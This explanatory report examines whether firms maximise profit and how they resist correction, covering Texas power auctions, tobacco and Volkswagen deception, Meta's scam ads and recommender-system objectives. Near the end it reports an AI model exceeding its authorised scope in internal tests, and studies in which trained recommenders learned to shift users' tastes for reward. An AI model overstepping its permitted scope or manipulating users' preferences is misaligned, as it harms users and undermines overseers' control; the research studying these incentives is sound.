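| Company | Actual gain from bidding, per hour | Best possible gain, per hour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | $3,422 | $4,333 | 79% |
| City of Bryan | $221 | $488 | 45% |
| TXU | $1,243 | $3,159 | 39% |
| Guadalupe | $140 | $2,380 | 6% |

Of the 35 companies, 22 scored below 20%, and two would have done better not to bid. The usual mistake was to ask too much for extra power and to offer too little for the replacement power they would buy if they cut output. Guadalupe, for example, had an adjustable plant that cost $28 per megawatt-hour to run, but in one auction it offered to sell extra power only at $33 or more and to buy replacement power only at $11 or less. At a market price of $20, it would have kept the plant running when it could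 have bought power to meet its contracts, and so missed a gain of $8 on every megawatt-hour.

Uncertainty about rivals doesn't explain these losses. Hortaçsu and Puller calculated what companies could have earned at the time by assuming that rivals would bid as they had three days earlier and choosing the best response. The average across companies was $1,193, compared with $1,204 for the best possible bids. Caution doesn't explain the losses either, because in their model the most profitable bid at each level of demand is the same however much a company dislikes risk.

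The researchers' preferred explanation for the poor bids is that bidding well is expensive. Consistent with this, companies with more to gain generally scored higher. Someone in the market told them that even a simple trading desk would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run, or about $114 an hour in running costs. Guadalupe lost about $2,240 in the hour they studied. If it lost that much in only one hour of each weekday, it would lose about $580,000 a year, which is less than the cost of running a desk, and it was right not to pay for one. If it lost similar amounts throughout the day, a desk would have paid for itself many times over. So the explanation is plausible for many of the small companies but hasn't been proved for all of them.

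Companies also learned slowly. Scores rose by about 10 percentage points a year, so a company that started at 15% would need more than eight years to reach 100%. British generators may have learned faster. Doraszelski and colleagues, cited in Kasberger and Woodward (2025), found that bidding in a deregulated British electricity market fitted the theory after three to four years. *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) attributes much of the variation in Texas to differences in how well companies reason about each other. It uses a cognitive hierarchy model, in which each company assumes that its rivals think fewer steps ahead than it does.

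The companies that failed to maximise profit raised production costs more than the ones that succeeded. On the days with complete data, the power in these auctions cost 27% more to produce than necessary, an excess of $6,303 an hour. Hortaçsu and Puller attribute $1,203 of this to six companies that bid strategically, including Reliant, and the other $5,100 to everyone else. The smaller companies' cheap plants stood idle because their owners asked too high a price for the power.

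These auctions handled only 2–5% of the electricity in Texas. Hortaçsu and Puller estimate that the companies earned, on average, about 80% of their overall potential profit if they did as well as possible on their contracts. This is an upper bound, because nobody outside the companies knew the contract prices.

### One price in every store

A retail chain may forgo profit by charging the same price everywhere. Suppose it buys lamps for $6 and sells them in a rich town and a poor one.

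| | Units sold at $10 | Units sold at $12 | Profit at $10 | Profit at $12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich town | 80 | 70 | $320 | $420 |
| Poor town | 100 | 60 | $400 | $360 |

The best single price is $12, which earns $780. Charging $12 in the rich town and $10 in the poor one would earn $820, so uniform pricing costs the retailer about 5% of its potential profit.

Standard models of retail assume that a chain charges the same prices in all its stores. Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, associate this assumption with work by DellaVigna and Gentzkow. Prices during the Great Recession fit uniform pricing. When house prices fell in one county and people there cut their spending, chains with stores there also changed their prices in distant counties. A chain that set each store's prices to suit that store's customers would have had little reason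 to do this.

Whether this is a failure to maximise profit depends on what else local prices would cost the chain. In the example, the retailer would be right to charge $12 in both towns if setting a second price cost more than $40 in staff time, or if customers in the rich town found out about the lower price and shopped elsewhere. Kim and Navarrete find that some products are priced more uniformly than others, even within food categories. This makes it less likely that a single obstacle, such as an old computer system that can hold only one price per product, explains the whole pattern.

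### Fourth downs in American football

Small stakes can't explain every departure from profit maximisation. In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. If it is still short after three, it can kick the ball or "go for it", which means using its last attempt to cover the remaining distance. If that attempt fails, the other team takes over where the ball stopped. Romer (2006), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, uses this choice to test the view that competition leads firms to make maximising choices. The choice suits the test because coaches are very well paid, the decision is fairly simple, and teams can easily copy each other.

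*It's Fourth Down and What Does the Bellman Equation Say?*, an earlier version of the research, uses nearly every regular-season game from 1998 to 2000 to estimate how many points having the ball is worth at each place on the field. It does this with dynamic programming, which values a position by the points a team can expect to score from it plus the value of the position that follows. If the other team would have the ball next, the value of that next position is subtracted instead.

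Suppose a team is two yards from the goal line. A short kick is almost certain to earn 3 points, while a touchdown would earn about 7. If the team would score a touchdown 45% of the time, trying for one is worth 3.15 points on average. A failed attempt also leaves the opponents close to their own goal line, which is a worse position than they would usually have after a successful kick. So the team should try for the touchdown even if its chance of scoring is a little lower than 45%.

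Romer found that teams kicked far too often on fourth down. According to *strategies on fourth down from a mathematical point of view*, he concluded that a team at midfield should on average go for it if it needs five yards or less, and that even a team on its own 10-yard line should if it needs three or less. Early in the game, teams almost always kicked on fourth down.

His figures depend on how often these attempts would have succeeded. Teams made so few that he estimated the success rate from third-down plays, which are a fair guide only if both sides play much the same way on fourth down. Winning is also only a proxy for profit, since an owner might make nearly as much money from a popular team that loses a few more games. But it is hard to see how kicking more often would bring in extra money.

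Romer, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do football coaches maximize returns?* (2006), suggested that the people involved may care about something besides winning and losing. A coach may, for example, take more blame for a failed gamble than for a defeat after a series of ordinary kicks. He would then be protecting his job even though this hurt the team, much as Jensen and Meckling would expect of a manager. If coaches had not known the odds, they should have changed their decisions once Romer published them. *What was lost?*, which covers research up to 2015, mentions a New York Times tool that gave the recommended choice during games, but states that there was still no known evidence that coaches had changed their decisions.

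### Whose profit

A firm can also give up some of its own profit to increase another firm's. As Hart and Zingales point out, shareholders who own several competing firms may prefer them not to compete too hard. Suppose raising the price of a lamp would reduce our retailer's profit by $20 but send customers to a rival, which would earn an extra $50. The retailer will keep the lower price if it maximises only its own profit, but will raise it if it values each dollar of the rival's profit at more than 40 cents of its own. An economist needs to know the retailer's costs to tell these cases apart, because a high price could also mean that its lamps are expensive to make.

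The Texas data are good enough for a version of this test. Companies that were secretly working together would ask for high prices to keep supply short, so collusion might explain the steep bids. Hortaçsu and Puller think this is unlikely, because the small companies would have had to collude without the large ones, which had more to gain from high prices.

They also compared companies owned by investors with those owned by cities, whose officials might care more about cheap or reliable power than about profit. After allowing for size and technology, the city-owned companies scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. Having shareholders who wanted profit apparently mattered less than having enough money at stake to justify a trading desk.

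### What the departures suggest

Random mistakes would fall on both sides of the best choice. The small Texas companies consistently left their plants alone too often, and football coaches consistently kicked too often. A consistent error can come from another goal or from a false belief, such as the retailer's belief that too few people would buy a lamp at $12. Larger stakes should correct a false belief, because they make it worth paying someone to check it. They should have much less effect on a manager who is pursuing his own goals.

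By this reasoning, most of the Texas companies probably wanted profit but didn't think these auctions were worth much effort. Coaches are more likely to have had another goal, since they faced high stakes and could read the correct answer in a newspaper. The farm studies can't show whether farmers had another goal, because it is hard to tell a bad harvest from a bad decision.

None of these studies found a firm that maximised profit exactly. Reliant, a large company making a daily decision with a lot of money at stake, came closest. A retailer facing an order that would cost it $5 million a year has a similar reason to work out its best response, even if it has never bothered to find the best price for a lamp in each town. It might give less attention to an order that would cost only a few thousand dollars, which could go unanswered for months without anyone deciding to resist it.

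## How firms respond to regulators, courts and owners

Suppose a proposed rule would cost a firm $500 million, and lobbying would make it 5 percentage points less likely to pass. A firm that maximises profit would pay up to $25 million for that lobbying (0.05 × $500 million). It may also choose to spend less and accept a smaller effect. If the first $5 million reduces the probability by four points, that reduction is worth $20 million. The fifth point would cost another $20 million but is worth only $5 million, so the firm should spend only the first $5 million.

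Decisions worth this much are common in Washington, so we might expect firms to spend heavily on politics. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder) describes two extreme views. One is that contributors have considerable influence over legislators, and the other is that they get little for their money because no single contribution does much to decide an election or a vote. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, mostly supports the second view. Campaign contributions have probably fallen as a share of GDP over the past century, and only one in four earlier studies found that they buy votes. The researchers conclude that the real puzzle is why organised interests give at all.

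Firms may also hold back from opposing a rule because their rivals would share the benefits. If the rule would cost each of ten firms $500 million, making it 5 percentage points less likely is worth $250 million to the group, but each firm would rather the other nine paid for the effort.

Lobbying may pay better than campaign contributions. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2015) studied all federal energy legislation in the 110th Congress (2007 and 2008). She found that lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy passed, but that its average return was over 130%. A small effect can bring a large return when a lot of money is at stake. If a rule would cost a firm $500 million, spending $1 million to make it 0.46 percentage points less likely would return 130%, because that reduction is worth $2.3 million.

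A firm that spends $5 million on lobbying to gain $20 million earns an average return of 300%, but it is still right not to spend more if another dollar of lobbying would gain it less than a dollar. A high average return therefore doesn't show that firms lobby too little. Kang (2015), in an article for the London School of Economics, writes that interest groups may also keep some policies off the agenda altogether. An estimate based on bills that reached Congress would miss that effect.

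*The Market for Political Influence* repeats a much higher estimate. A coalition of multinationals spent $282 million lobbying for a 2004 tax law and saved $88.6 billion, supposedly a return of more than 22,000%. This estimate attributes the whole saving to the lobbying. If the lobbying made the law only 5 percentage points more likely to pass, its expected value was $4.4 billion, or about 16 times its cost. To break even, it needed to raise the chance of passage by about a third of a percentage point.

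Firms seem to spend more on lobbying when more is at stake. Ashwin Rode used a prediction market, in which people bet on whether a US climate bill would pass in 2009 or 2010, to estimate how much the bill would change each firm's value. Firms whose value would change more spent more on lobbying over the bill. Investors also seem to think that lobbying is profitable. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* finds that when Congress restricted lobbying in 2007, shares in firms that lobbied did 0.7% worse than expected over three days and 1.4% worse over 21 days. The 21-day figure is less reliable because other news had more time to affect share prices.

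### The tobacco companies

Firms can also resist by hiding the evidence that would justify a correction. In December 1953, after researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of several American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a joint response. The next month they published a newspaper advertisement saying they believed their products were not injurious to health. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer wrote in a memo that nicotine was addictive, but in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress they believed it was not.

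The US government sued tobacco companies in 1999, and Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in 2006. She found that they had conspired to deceive the public for nearly 50 years, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. District Judge Gladys Kessler's Final Opinion* quotes her description of an industry that "survives, and profits, from selling a highly addictive product".

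The tobacco companies' deception looks like goal-driven resistance. The companies replaced their managers several times over those decades, so the deception can't have depended on one group of people protecting their jobs. Inertia might explain a slow admission, but not a paid campaign of denial. The incentive to resist may also have grown with time, because every year of denial added smokers who might later sue, which made admitting the truth more expensive.

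It is harder to classify the conduct of Philip Morris, which went on deleting old emails every month for about two years after the court had ordered it to preserve documents. According to the Department of Justice's history of the case, the judge found violations by eleven executives and officers "at the highest corporate level". Inertia could explain the deletions if nobody bothered to switch off the routine. It less easily explains why the company, which learned of the problem in February 2002, did not tell the court until June.

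The tobacco companies had begun to make concessions before the 2006 judgment. In 1998 the largest of them agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, and in 1999 Philip Morris acknowledged on its website that smoking causes cancer. The judgment added few financial penalties. The government had first sought $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the racketeering law did not allow this.

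Judge Kessler instead ordered the companies to publish corrections and to stop using words such as "light" and "low tar" that implied less danger, according to CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*. She also disbanded several of the industry's trade and research associations, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006). The companies appealed and then fought over the wording of the corrections. Newspapers and television stations did not start running them until November 2017, eleven years after the judgment.

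### Volkswagen's emissions software

In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty in the United States and accepted a statement of facts about its fraud. According to that statement, supervisors in its engine department realised in 2006 that they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides and appeal to enough customers. Engineers wrote software that detected official tests and fully applied the emissions controls only during them. Some employees objected, but a senior supervisor decided to go ahead and told people at a meeting, in effect, not to get caught.

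In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University tested Volkswagen cars on the road and found emissions far above the limit. Volkswagen's staff gave regulators false technical explanations and recalled cars for a software update, which also made the software better at recognising an emissions test. California's regulator kept testing and refused to approve the next year's diesel models without an explanation. In August 2015 an employee told the regulator about the software, against his supervisors' instructions, and the company formally admitted using it two weeks later. Around the same time, employees deleted thousands of documents.

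The people behind the fraud may have been pursuing profit, even though it eventually cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. That was about €2,700 for each of the roughly 11 million cars affected. If managers in 2006 thought they had a 10% chance of being caught, the expected cost was about €270 a car, and the software might have looked profitable for the firm.

The supervisors also had personal reasons, since they were responsible for an engine that didn't work as promised and admitting this could have ended their careers. By 2014 these reasons may have conflicted with the firm's interests. Shareholders might have done better from an early confession, but the people who had approved the software would still have lost their jobs or gone to prison. The concealment in 2014 and 2015 is therefore stronger evidence than the original decision that managers were defending themselves. Inertia explains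 little, since the engineers were improving the software while regulators investigated it.

### Meta and scam advertisements

In November 2025 Reuters began publishing details from Meta's internal documents on scam advertising. The articles, collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, report that Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the documents gave a selective view.

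Staff compared this revenue with the likely penalties. In a November 2024 document, they calculated that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk. According to another document, Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion. The November document also said that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to force them to. Stone denied that this was company policy.

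One remedy was to verify the identity of every advertiser. Meta staff thought this would cost about $2 billion to introduce and might reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion a year at 2024 levels. They also thought the company could do it in any country within six weeks, so inertia can't explain years of delay. Meta's response depended on what regulators did.

| Place | What Meta faced | What Meta did |
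|---|---|---|
| Japan | Officials were searching its public library of ads for scams, and it feared they would require verification | Ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found |
| Hong Kong | Regulators were considering mandatory verification of financial advertisers | Helped to draft a voluntary charter that contained no new commitments |
| Taiwan | Regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad | Verified advertisers before the deadline |

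Meta accepted verification where refusing would have cost more. In Taiwan, its staff calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed its entire profit there. Comparing the three places comes close to testing how a firm responds to the same correction when the effect on profit changes, although the places also differ in other ways.

Staff removed real scams through their searches in Japan, and Stone said the searches were not misleading. But staff wrote that they wanted to make such ads "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. A firm that wanted only to reduce fraud would have had no reason to focus on the searches officials were making.

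Some of the harm in other countries occurred without anyone at Meta deciding to resist regulation. Meta's software was already placing ads in whichever markets an advertiser had chosen, so when verification blocked an ad in Taiwan, the software showed it more often elsewhere. This recovered much of the lost revenue.

Managers may also have been protecting their own sales targets. In 2024 a special team at Meta cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of the company's advertising revenue from China. According to the documents, Meta paused its work after the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, weighed in, and later disbanded the team. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams. If Zuckerberg wanted the work paused, a conflict between managers and owners is an unlikely explanation, because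 he controls most of the shareholder votes.

Meta has done more since, though under growing pressure. Stone told Reuters in December 2025 that 70% of Meta's revenue came from verified advertisers, up from 55% in 2024. In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads, following lawsuits by the Consumer Federation of America and Santa Clara County in California (Engadget, *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*). The state wants Meta to pay penalties and give up its gains from the ads (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). Meta calls the suit unfounded.

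In December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's handling of scam ads broke the Digital Services Act. WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* reports that the fine could reach 6% of annual revenue, which topped $200 billion in 2025. That would be about $12 billion, twelve times the penalties Meta's staff had anticipated. A profit-maximising firm would multiply the fine by the chance of paying it, so a 5% chance of a $12 billion fine would have an expected cost of only $600 million.

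Meta rejected the findings. But it had just avoided a fine in another part of the same investigation by agreeing to make illegal content easier to report, according to Hindustan Times' *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*. That change probably cost much less than turning away advertisers would, so we would expect a firm pursuing profit to accept the first correction and fight the second. We would also expect this if Meta honestly thinks the Commission is wrong about the scams.

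### What changes corporate conduct

Research does not clearly show that a large enough fine deters corporate crime, as it should if firms weigh fines against profits. Schell-Busey et al. (2016), in *What Works?*, combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime. They sorted these attempts into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (such as inspections) and combinations of treatments. Regulatory policy was the only single treatment that significantly deterred companies, and its effect varied with the type of study. Combinations had a consistent, significant effect.

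This doesn't show that punishment is useless, because many of the fines may have been too small, like the $1 billion Meta expected to pay, or too unlikely. If breaking a rule earns a firm $10 million and it has a one in five chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $50 million to make the violation unprofitable. Inspections could make the same fine more effective by raising the chance of being caught, which might be why combinations work better.

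Taiwan used a combination too. Its government says investment scam ads fell by 96% after it tightened the rules. But it had also built a website for reporting fraud and a system to scan Meta's ads, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the fines.

The average results may also hide large differences, since "corporate crime" covers very different kinds of conduct. *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018) uses data from this research to argue that meta-analysis is problematic when a field's concepts are unclear. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016) calls the 2016 review diligent but notes that the underlying studies were limited for most of its tests.

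Fines on a firm may also fail to deter rule-breaking because its managers don't pay them. Suppose a manager who owns 10% of a retailer can earn a $2 million bonus by breaking a rule, and the firm would certainly pay a $10 million fine. Her share of the fine is $1 million, so she still gains $1 million. In the Philip Morris case, the judge set the penalty for the deleted emails at $250,000 for each of the eleven executives, but the company had to pay it.

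Personal liability would change that calculation. American courts sentenced two Volkswagen employees, James Liang and Oliver Schmidt, to 40 months and seven years in prison. The threat of prison probably discourages people from starting a fraud, but it gives those who have started one a stronger reason to hide it, and they may keep hiding it after the firm would be better off confessing. The 2016 review doesn't show which effect is larger, because it groups different kinds of punishment together. A regulator could reduce the incentive to hide fraud by offering leniency to employees who come forward early.

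### Correction by owners

Shareholders can correct a firm by replacing its directors or by selling it to someone who will run it differently. Managers can make both harder. One defence is the poison pill, which lets every shareholder except a hostile bidder buy new shares cheaply once the bidder's stake passes a set level, often 10% to 20%. This shrinks the bidder's stake and makes the takeover much more expensive. Another defence is the staggered board. Shareholders elect only a third of its directors each year, so a bidder must win two annual elections to gain control.

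Managers who use these defences may be protecting their jobs, which would be the kind of agency cost Jensen and Meckling described, or they may be holding out for a better price. If a retailer is worth $60 million and someone offers $70 million, directors who want the most for shareholders might use a poison pill while they look for a buyer who would pay $80 million. They should accept that higher offer if it comes, whereas directors who want to keep their positions would find reasons to refuse it too.

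Twitter's board first resisted a change of owner and later went to court to enforce it. In April 2022 the board adopted a poison pill the day after Elon Musk offered $54.20 a share. Ten days later, after he had arranged the money, it accepted the same price, which was 38% above the share price before he revealed his stake in the company. When Musk tried to withdraw in July, Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase, even though he was likely to replace its managers. He completed it in October and immediately fired the chief executive.

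A sale at a premium leaves shareholders better off, so a firm that serves them has no reason to resist it, even though the firm will lose its independence and perhaps cease to exist. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms generally try to survive. Managers' goals can still conflict with the sale, so many firms give their executives less reason to resist by promising them large payments if they lose their jobs in a takeover.

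Other shareholders have much less power when a founder holds most of the votes. At Meta, other investors can sell their shares or complain, but they can't outvote Mark Zuckerberg. Outsiders can't take over the company without his consent, however much they offer the other shareholders.

### Firms that accept correction

Some firms act before anyone forces them to. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it said it had verified more than 90% of them, according to Reuters articles collected by the Pulitzer Prizes. Google sells advertising too, so wanting advertising revenue doesn't by itself lead a firm to resist verification. Google may have expected moving early to be more profitable, either because trustworthy ads would be worth more in the long run or because regulators would require verification anyway.

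In the 1990s, the small Liggett Group split from the other tobacco companies by settling lawsuits, handing over documents and admitting that smoking causes cancer and that nicotine is addictive. CancerNetwork reports that Judge Kessler exempted Liggett from her remedies. Profit may also have been a motive, since the settlements limited what Liggett might owe, and its owner was trying to gain control of a larger tobacco company that would have benefited from similar terms.

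Dick's Sporting Goods is a better candidate for a firm that gave up profit, since its head said he didn't care about the financial effect of restricting gun sales. But this is only his own account, and customers may have rewarded him for it.

AI companies have also held back products. OpenAI shelved the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

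Both companies probably gave up revenue, at least for a while. But a model that exceeds its instructions could damage customers' systems and lead to lawsuits, so a company that cared only about profit might have waited too. Stronger evidence would come from a company that withheld a model it expected to sell well, when it had little to fear from lawsuits or regulators and a rival was about to release something similar.

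## What software products optimise, and why they are hard to change

To change what a recommender optimises, an engineer first has to find where its objective is. It may be in rules that programmers wrote, such as a formula that adds up a viewer's predicted reactions to each clip. It may be in a model that the company trained on a proxy, and that model will favour whatever scored well in the training data. Or it may be in the company's habit of testing new versions and keeping those that raise some metric.

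A correction in one of these places can fail because of another. For example, a company might add a rule that lowers the score of insulting posts, then drop it after a test in which people spent less time on the product.

### One cycle of a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation algorithm, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). In August 2026 it released a much larger part, including the weights it gives to different reactions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's account of that release, explains how the software builds the "For You" feed. If we add the testing that large platforms routinely do, one cycle goes roughly as follows:

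1. The software gathers a few thousand posts, some from accounts the viewer follows and others that a model has picked out as promising.
2. A larger model makes about 60 predictions for each post, such as how likely the viewer is to like it, reply to it or report it.
3. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight that people at the company have set, and adds up the results.
4. It adjusts the totals. For example, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score.
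5. It sorts the posts, selects 50, removes any that break its visibility rules, and shows 35.
6. The company tries a change, such as a new weight for replies, on a random group of users. It compares them with a group that still has the old version (an A/B test) and keeps the version that does better on its chosen metric.

The score in the third step is Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of reaction i and wᵢ is its weight. A like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply 5. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"; Antipov, 2026) also lists weights of 1 for a repost, 20 for copying the post's link, −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post.

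Changing one weight can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose that only likes and replies matter, and that the model makes these predictions for one viewer:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 5 | Score if a reply counts 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 30% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.285 |
| Insult to the viewer's political party | 4% | 3% | 0.17 | 0.425 |

The dog comes first if the reply weight is below 6.5, and the insult comes first if it is higher. X has used both weights in the table. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, describes a 2023 list in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets. Twitter soon cut this to 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. A like counted as half a retweet in both lists,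 as it does now. The comparison across years is rough because X has also replaced the models that make the predictions.

The 2026 weights apply to the model's estimate of how likely this viewer is to take each action. Some readers overlooked this when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov writes that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. If the viewer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of reporting the insult, its score falls by about 0.05, from 0.17 to 0.12.

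Suppose the company tests both reply weights, and people spend 30 minutes a day on the product with the lower weight and 31 with the higher one. A company that chooses by time spent will keep the higher weight. The viewer will then see the insult first, even though no rule in the code mentions insults and the model only predicted replies accurately.

A trained model makes the predictions for X's feed, but people still set the weights. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale reports that the May 2026 code still uses a hand-tuned sum, with 22 weighted actions. Someone with the right permissions can therefore change what the feed favours by editing a number.

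### Finding the objective from outside

A published list of weights shows what a formula favours, but not which metric the company used to choose that list over another. *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes other gaps in what Twitter released in 2023. Twitter changed the weights so often that it kept them outside the code, and it had to publish them separately. It could not release its trained models without violating users' privacy, so outsiders couldn't rerun the ranking. The code showed that paying subscribers' tweets got two to four times their normal score, but this might more than quadruple their reach or less than double it, because each reader's reaction affects what the software does next.

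The 2026 release lets outsiders run some of the ranking systems. X still withholds the systems that use its AI model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* doubted that X runs the code it published, and the public has no easy way to check.

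Audits with test accounts don't depend on the company's honesty. Researchers control what an account watches and record what the software recommends to it. The difficulty is deciding how the account should behave, since one that always picks the most extreme suggestion will soon have an extreme feed. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* by giving automated accounts the viewing histories of real people. Some accounts then watched what the person had watched next, while others picked from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule.

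The automated accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan content than the real people had, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan content. When an account with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos. This is good evidence that YouTube's software was not pushing people towards extremes at the time, although the study came after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce borderline content. The method can't show whether recommendations change people's tastes, because automated accounts don't have tastes that could change.

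Another approach is to compare what a feed shows with what its users say they want. Where people's behaviour differs from their stated wishes, a feed that serves engagement should fit their behaviour better. Milli and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment on Twitter, reported in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They compared the tweets the algorithm chose with the most recent ones from accounts each person followed. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they did not prefer its political tweets. Political tweets therefore help to distinguish the goal of engagement from that of satisfaction, much as lamp prices distinguished revenue from profit.

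Replies may explain part of this gap. In autumn 2024, researchers recorded the feeds of 715 American X users and asked them about 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that fitted them. Only 6.8% of interactions were replies, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but people often replied to posts that went against their values. Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, thinks the algorithm learns more from replies than from more common reactions. The study was observational, so it can't prove this explanation, but a high reply weight would amplify such posts.

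In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose which values their feeds should promote, and the resulting order had no correlation with the engagement ranking. Stated preferences are also an imperfect guide to what is good for people. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by them reduced angry and hostile content but might reinforce echo chambers. Even so, the young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished news that draws engagement from news they thought an ideal feed should prioritise.

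### Serving users or changing them

A recommender can increase viewing by finding clips that suit a user's tastes or by changing those tastes. To work out when software has a reason to change them, researchers draw causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. Each diagram includes the system's decision and the utility that training rewards. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove that in a diagram with a single decision, the system can have an incentive to control something only if it lies on a path of arrows from the decision to the utility. Two paths matter for a recommender:

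- today's clip → time watched today
- today's clip → tomorrow's tastes → time watched tomorrow

If training rewards recommendation software only for what a user watches today, changing her tastes for tomorrow doesn't increase its reward. If training also rewards tomorrow's viewing, changing her tastes may increase the reward a lot. Suppose she would watch a cookery clip for 5 minutes today or a conspiracy clip for 4. The cookery clip would leave her tastes unchanged, so she would watch another for 5 minutes tomorrow, but the conspiracy clip would make her willing to watch another of its kind for 8. Rewarding only today's viewing therefore favours the cookery clip, while rewarding both days equally favours the conspiracy clip, by 12 minutes to 10.

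| What training rewards | Cookery today | Conspiracy today |
|---|---|---|
| Today's viewing | 5 | 4 |
| Both days' viewing | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| Both days' viewing, as predicted from today's tastes | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 + 5 = 9 |

Recommendation software has an incentive to show a viewer a conspiracy clip only if training rewards it for what she actually watches both today and tomorrow. Rewarding it for tomorrow's viewing as predicted from her tastes today removes this incentive. But as Kenton and colleagues pointed out, the incentive returns if the company keeps updating those predictions from her recent clicks.

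X's published formula resembles the top row, because it scores each post by the viewer's predicted reactions to that post. But the company's tests could still favour versions that change people. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrate this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They rewarded programs only for immediate results, in a simple environment where giving up some reward in one round would increase the reward available in the next. A program that maximises only immediate reward should never give any up. Some programs learned to do so once the researchers trained several side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best.

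An A/B test that runs for weeks might select recommenders in a similar way. Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem by moving programs between environments, so that a program didn't benefit from changes it had made. A company could try something similar by regularly reassigning users to different test groups.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested software that was trained with rewards for long-term engagement. It learned to shift the tastes of simulated users. The researchers then estimated how those tastes would have developed under a feed they considered safe, and penalised the software for moving tastes away from that estimate. This reduced the shifts, and the software could still hold users' attention. But the researchers had written the rules by which the simulated users' tastes changed, and nobody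 knows how closely real people follow such rules.

The best evidence that a deployed feed changes its users is an experiment by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, which randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. The communication researcher Timothy Graham reports that the experiment had 4,965 participants, and that those who switched became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans. According to a blog post with the same title as the paper, their views did not change back when the algorithm was turned off, partly because it had led them to follow new accounts.

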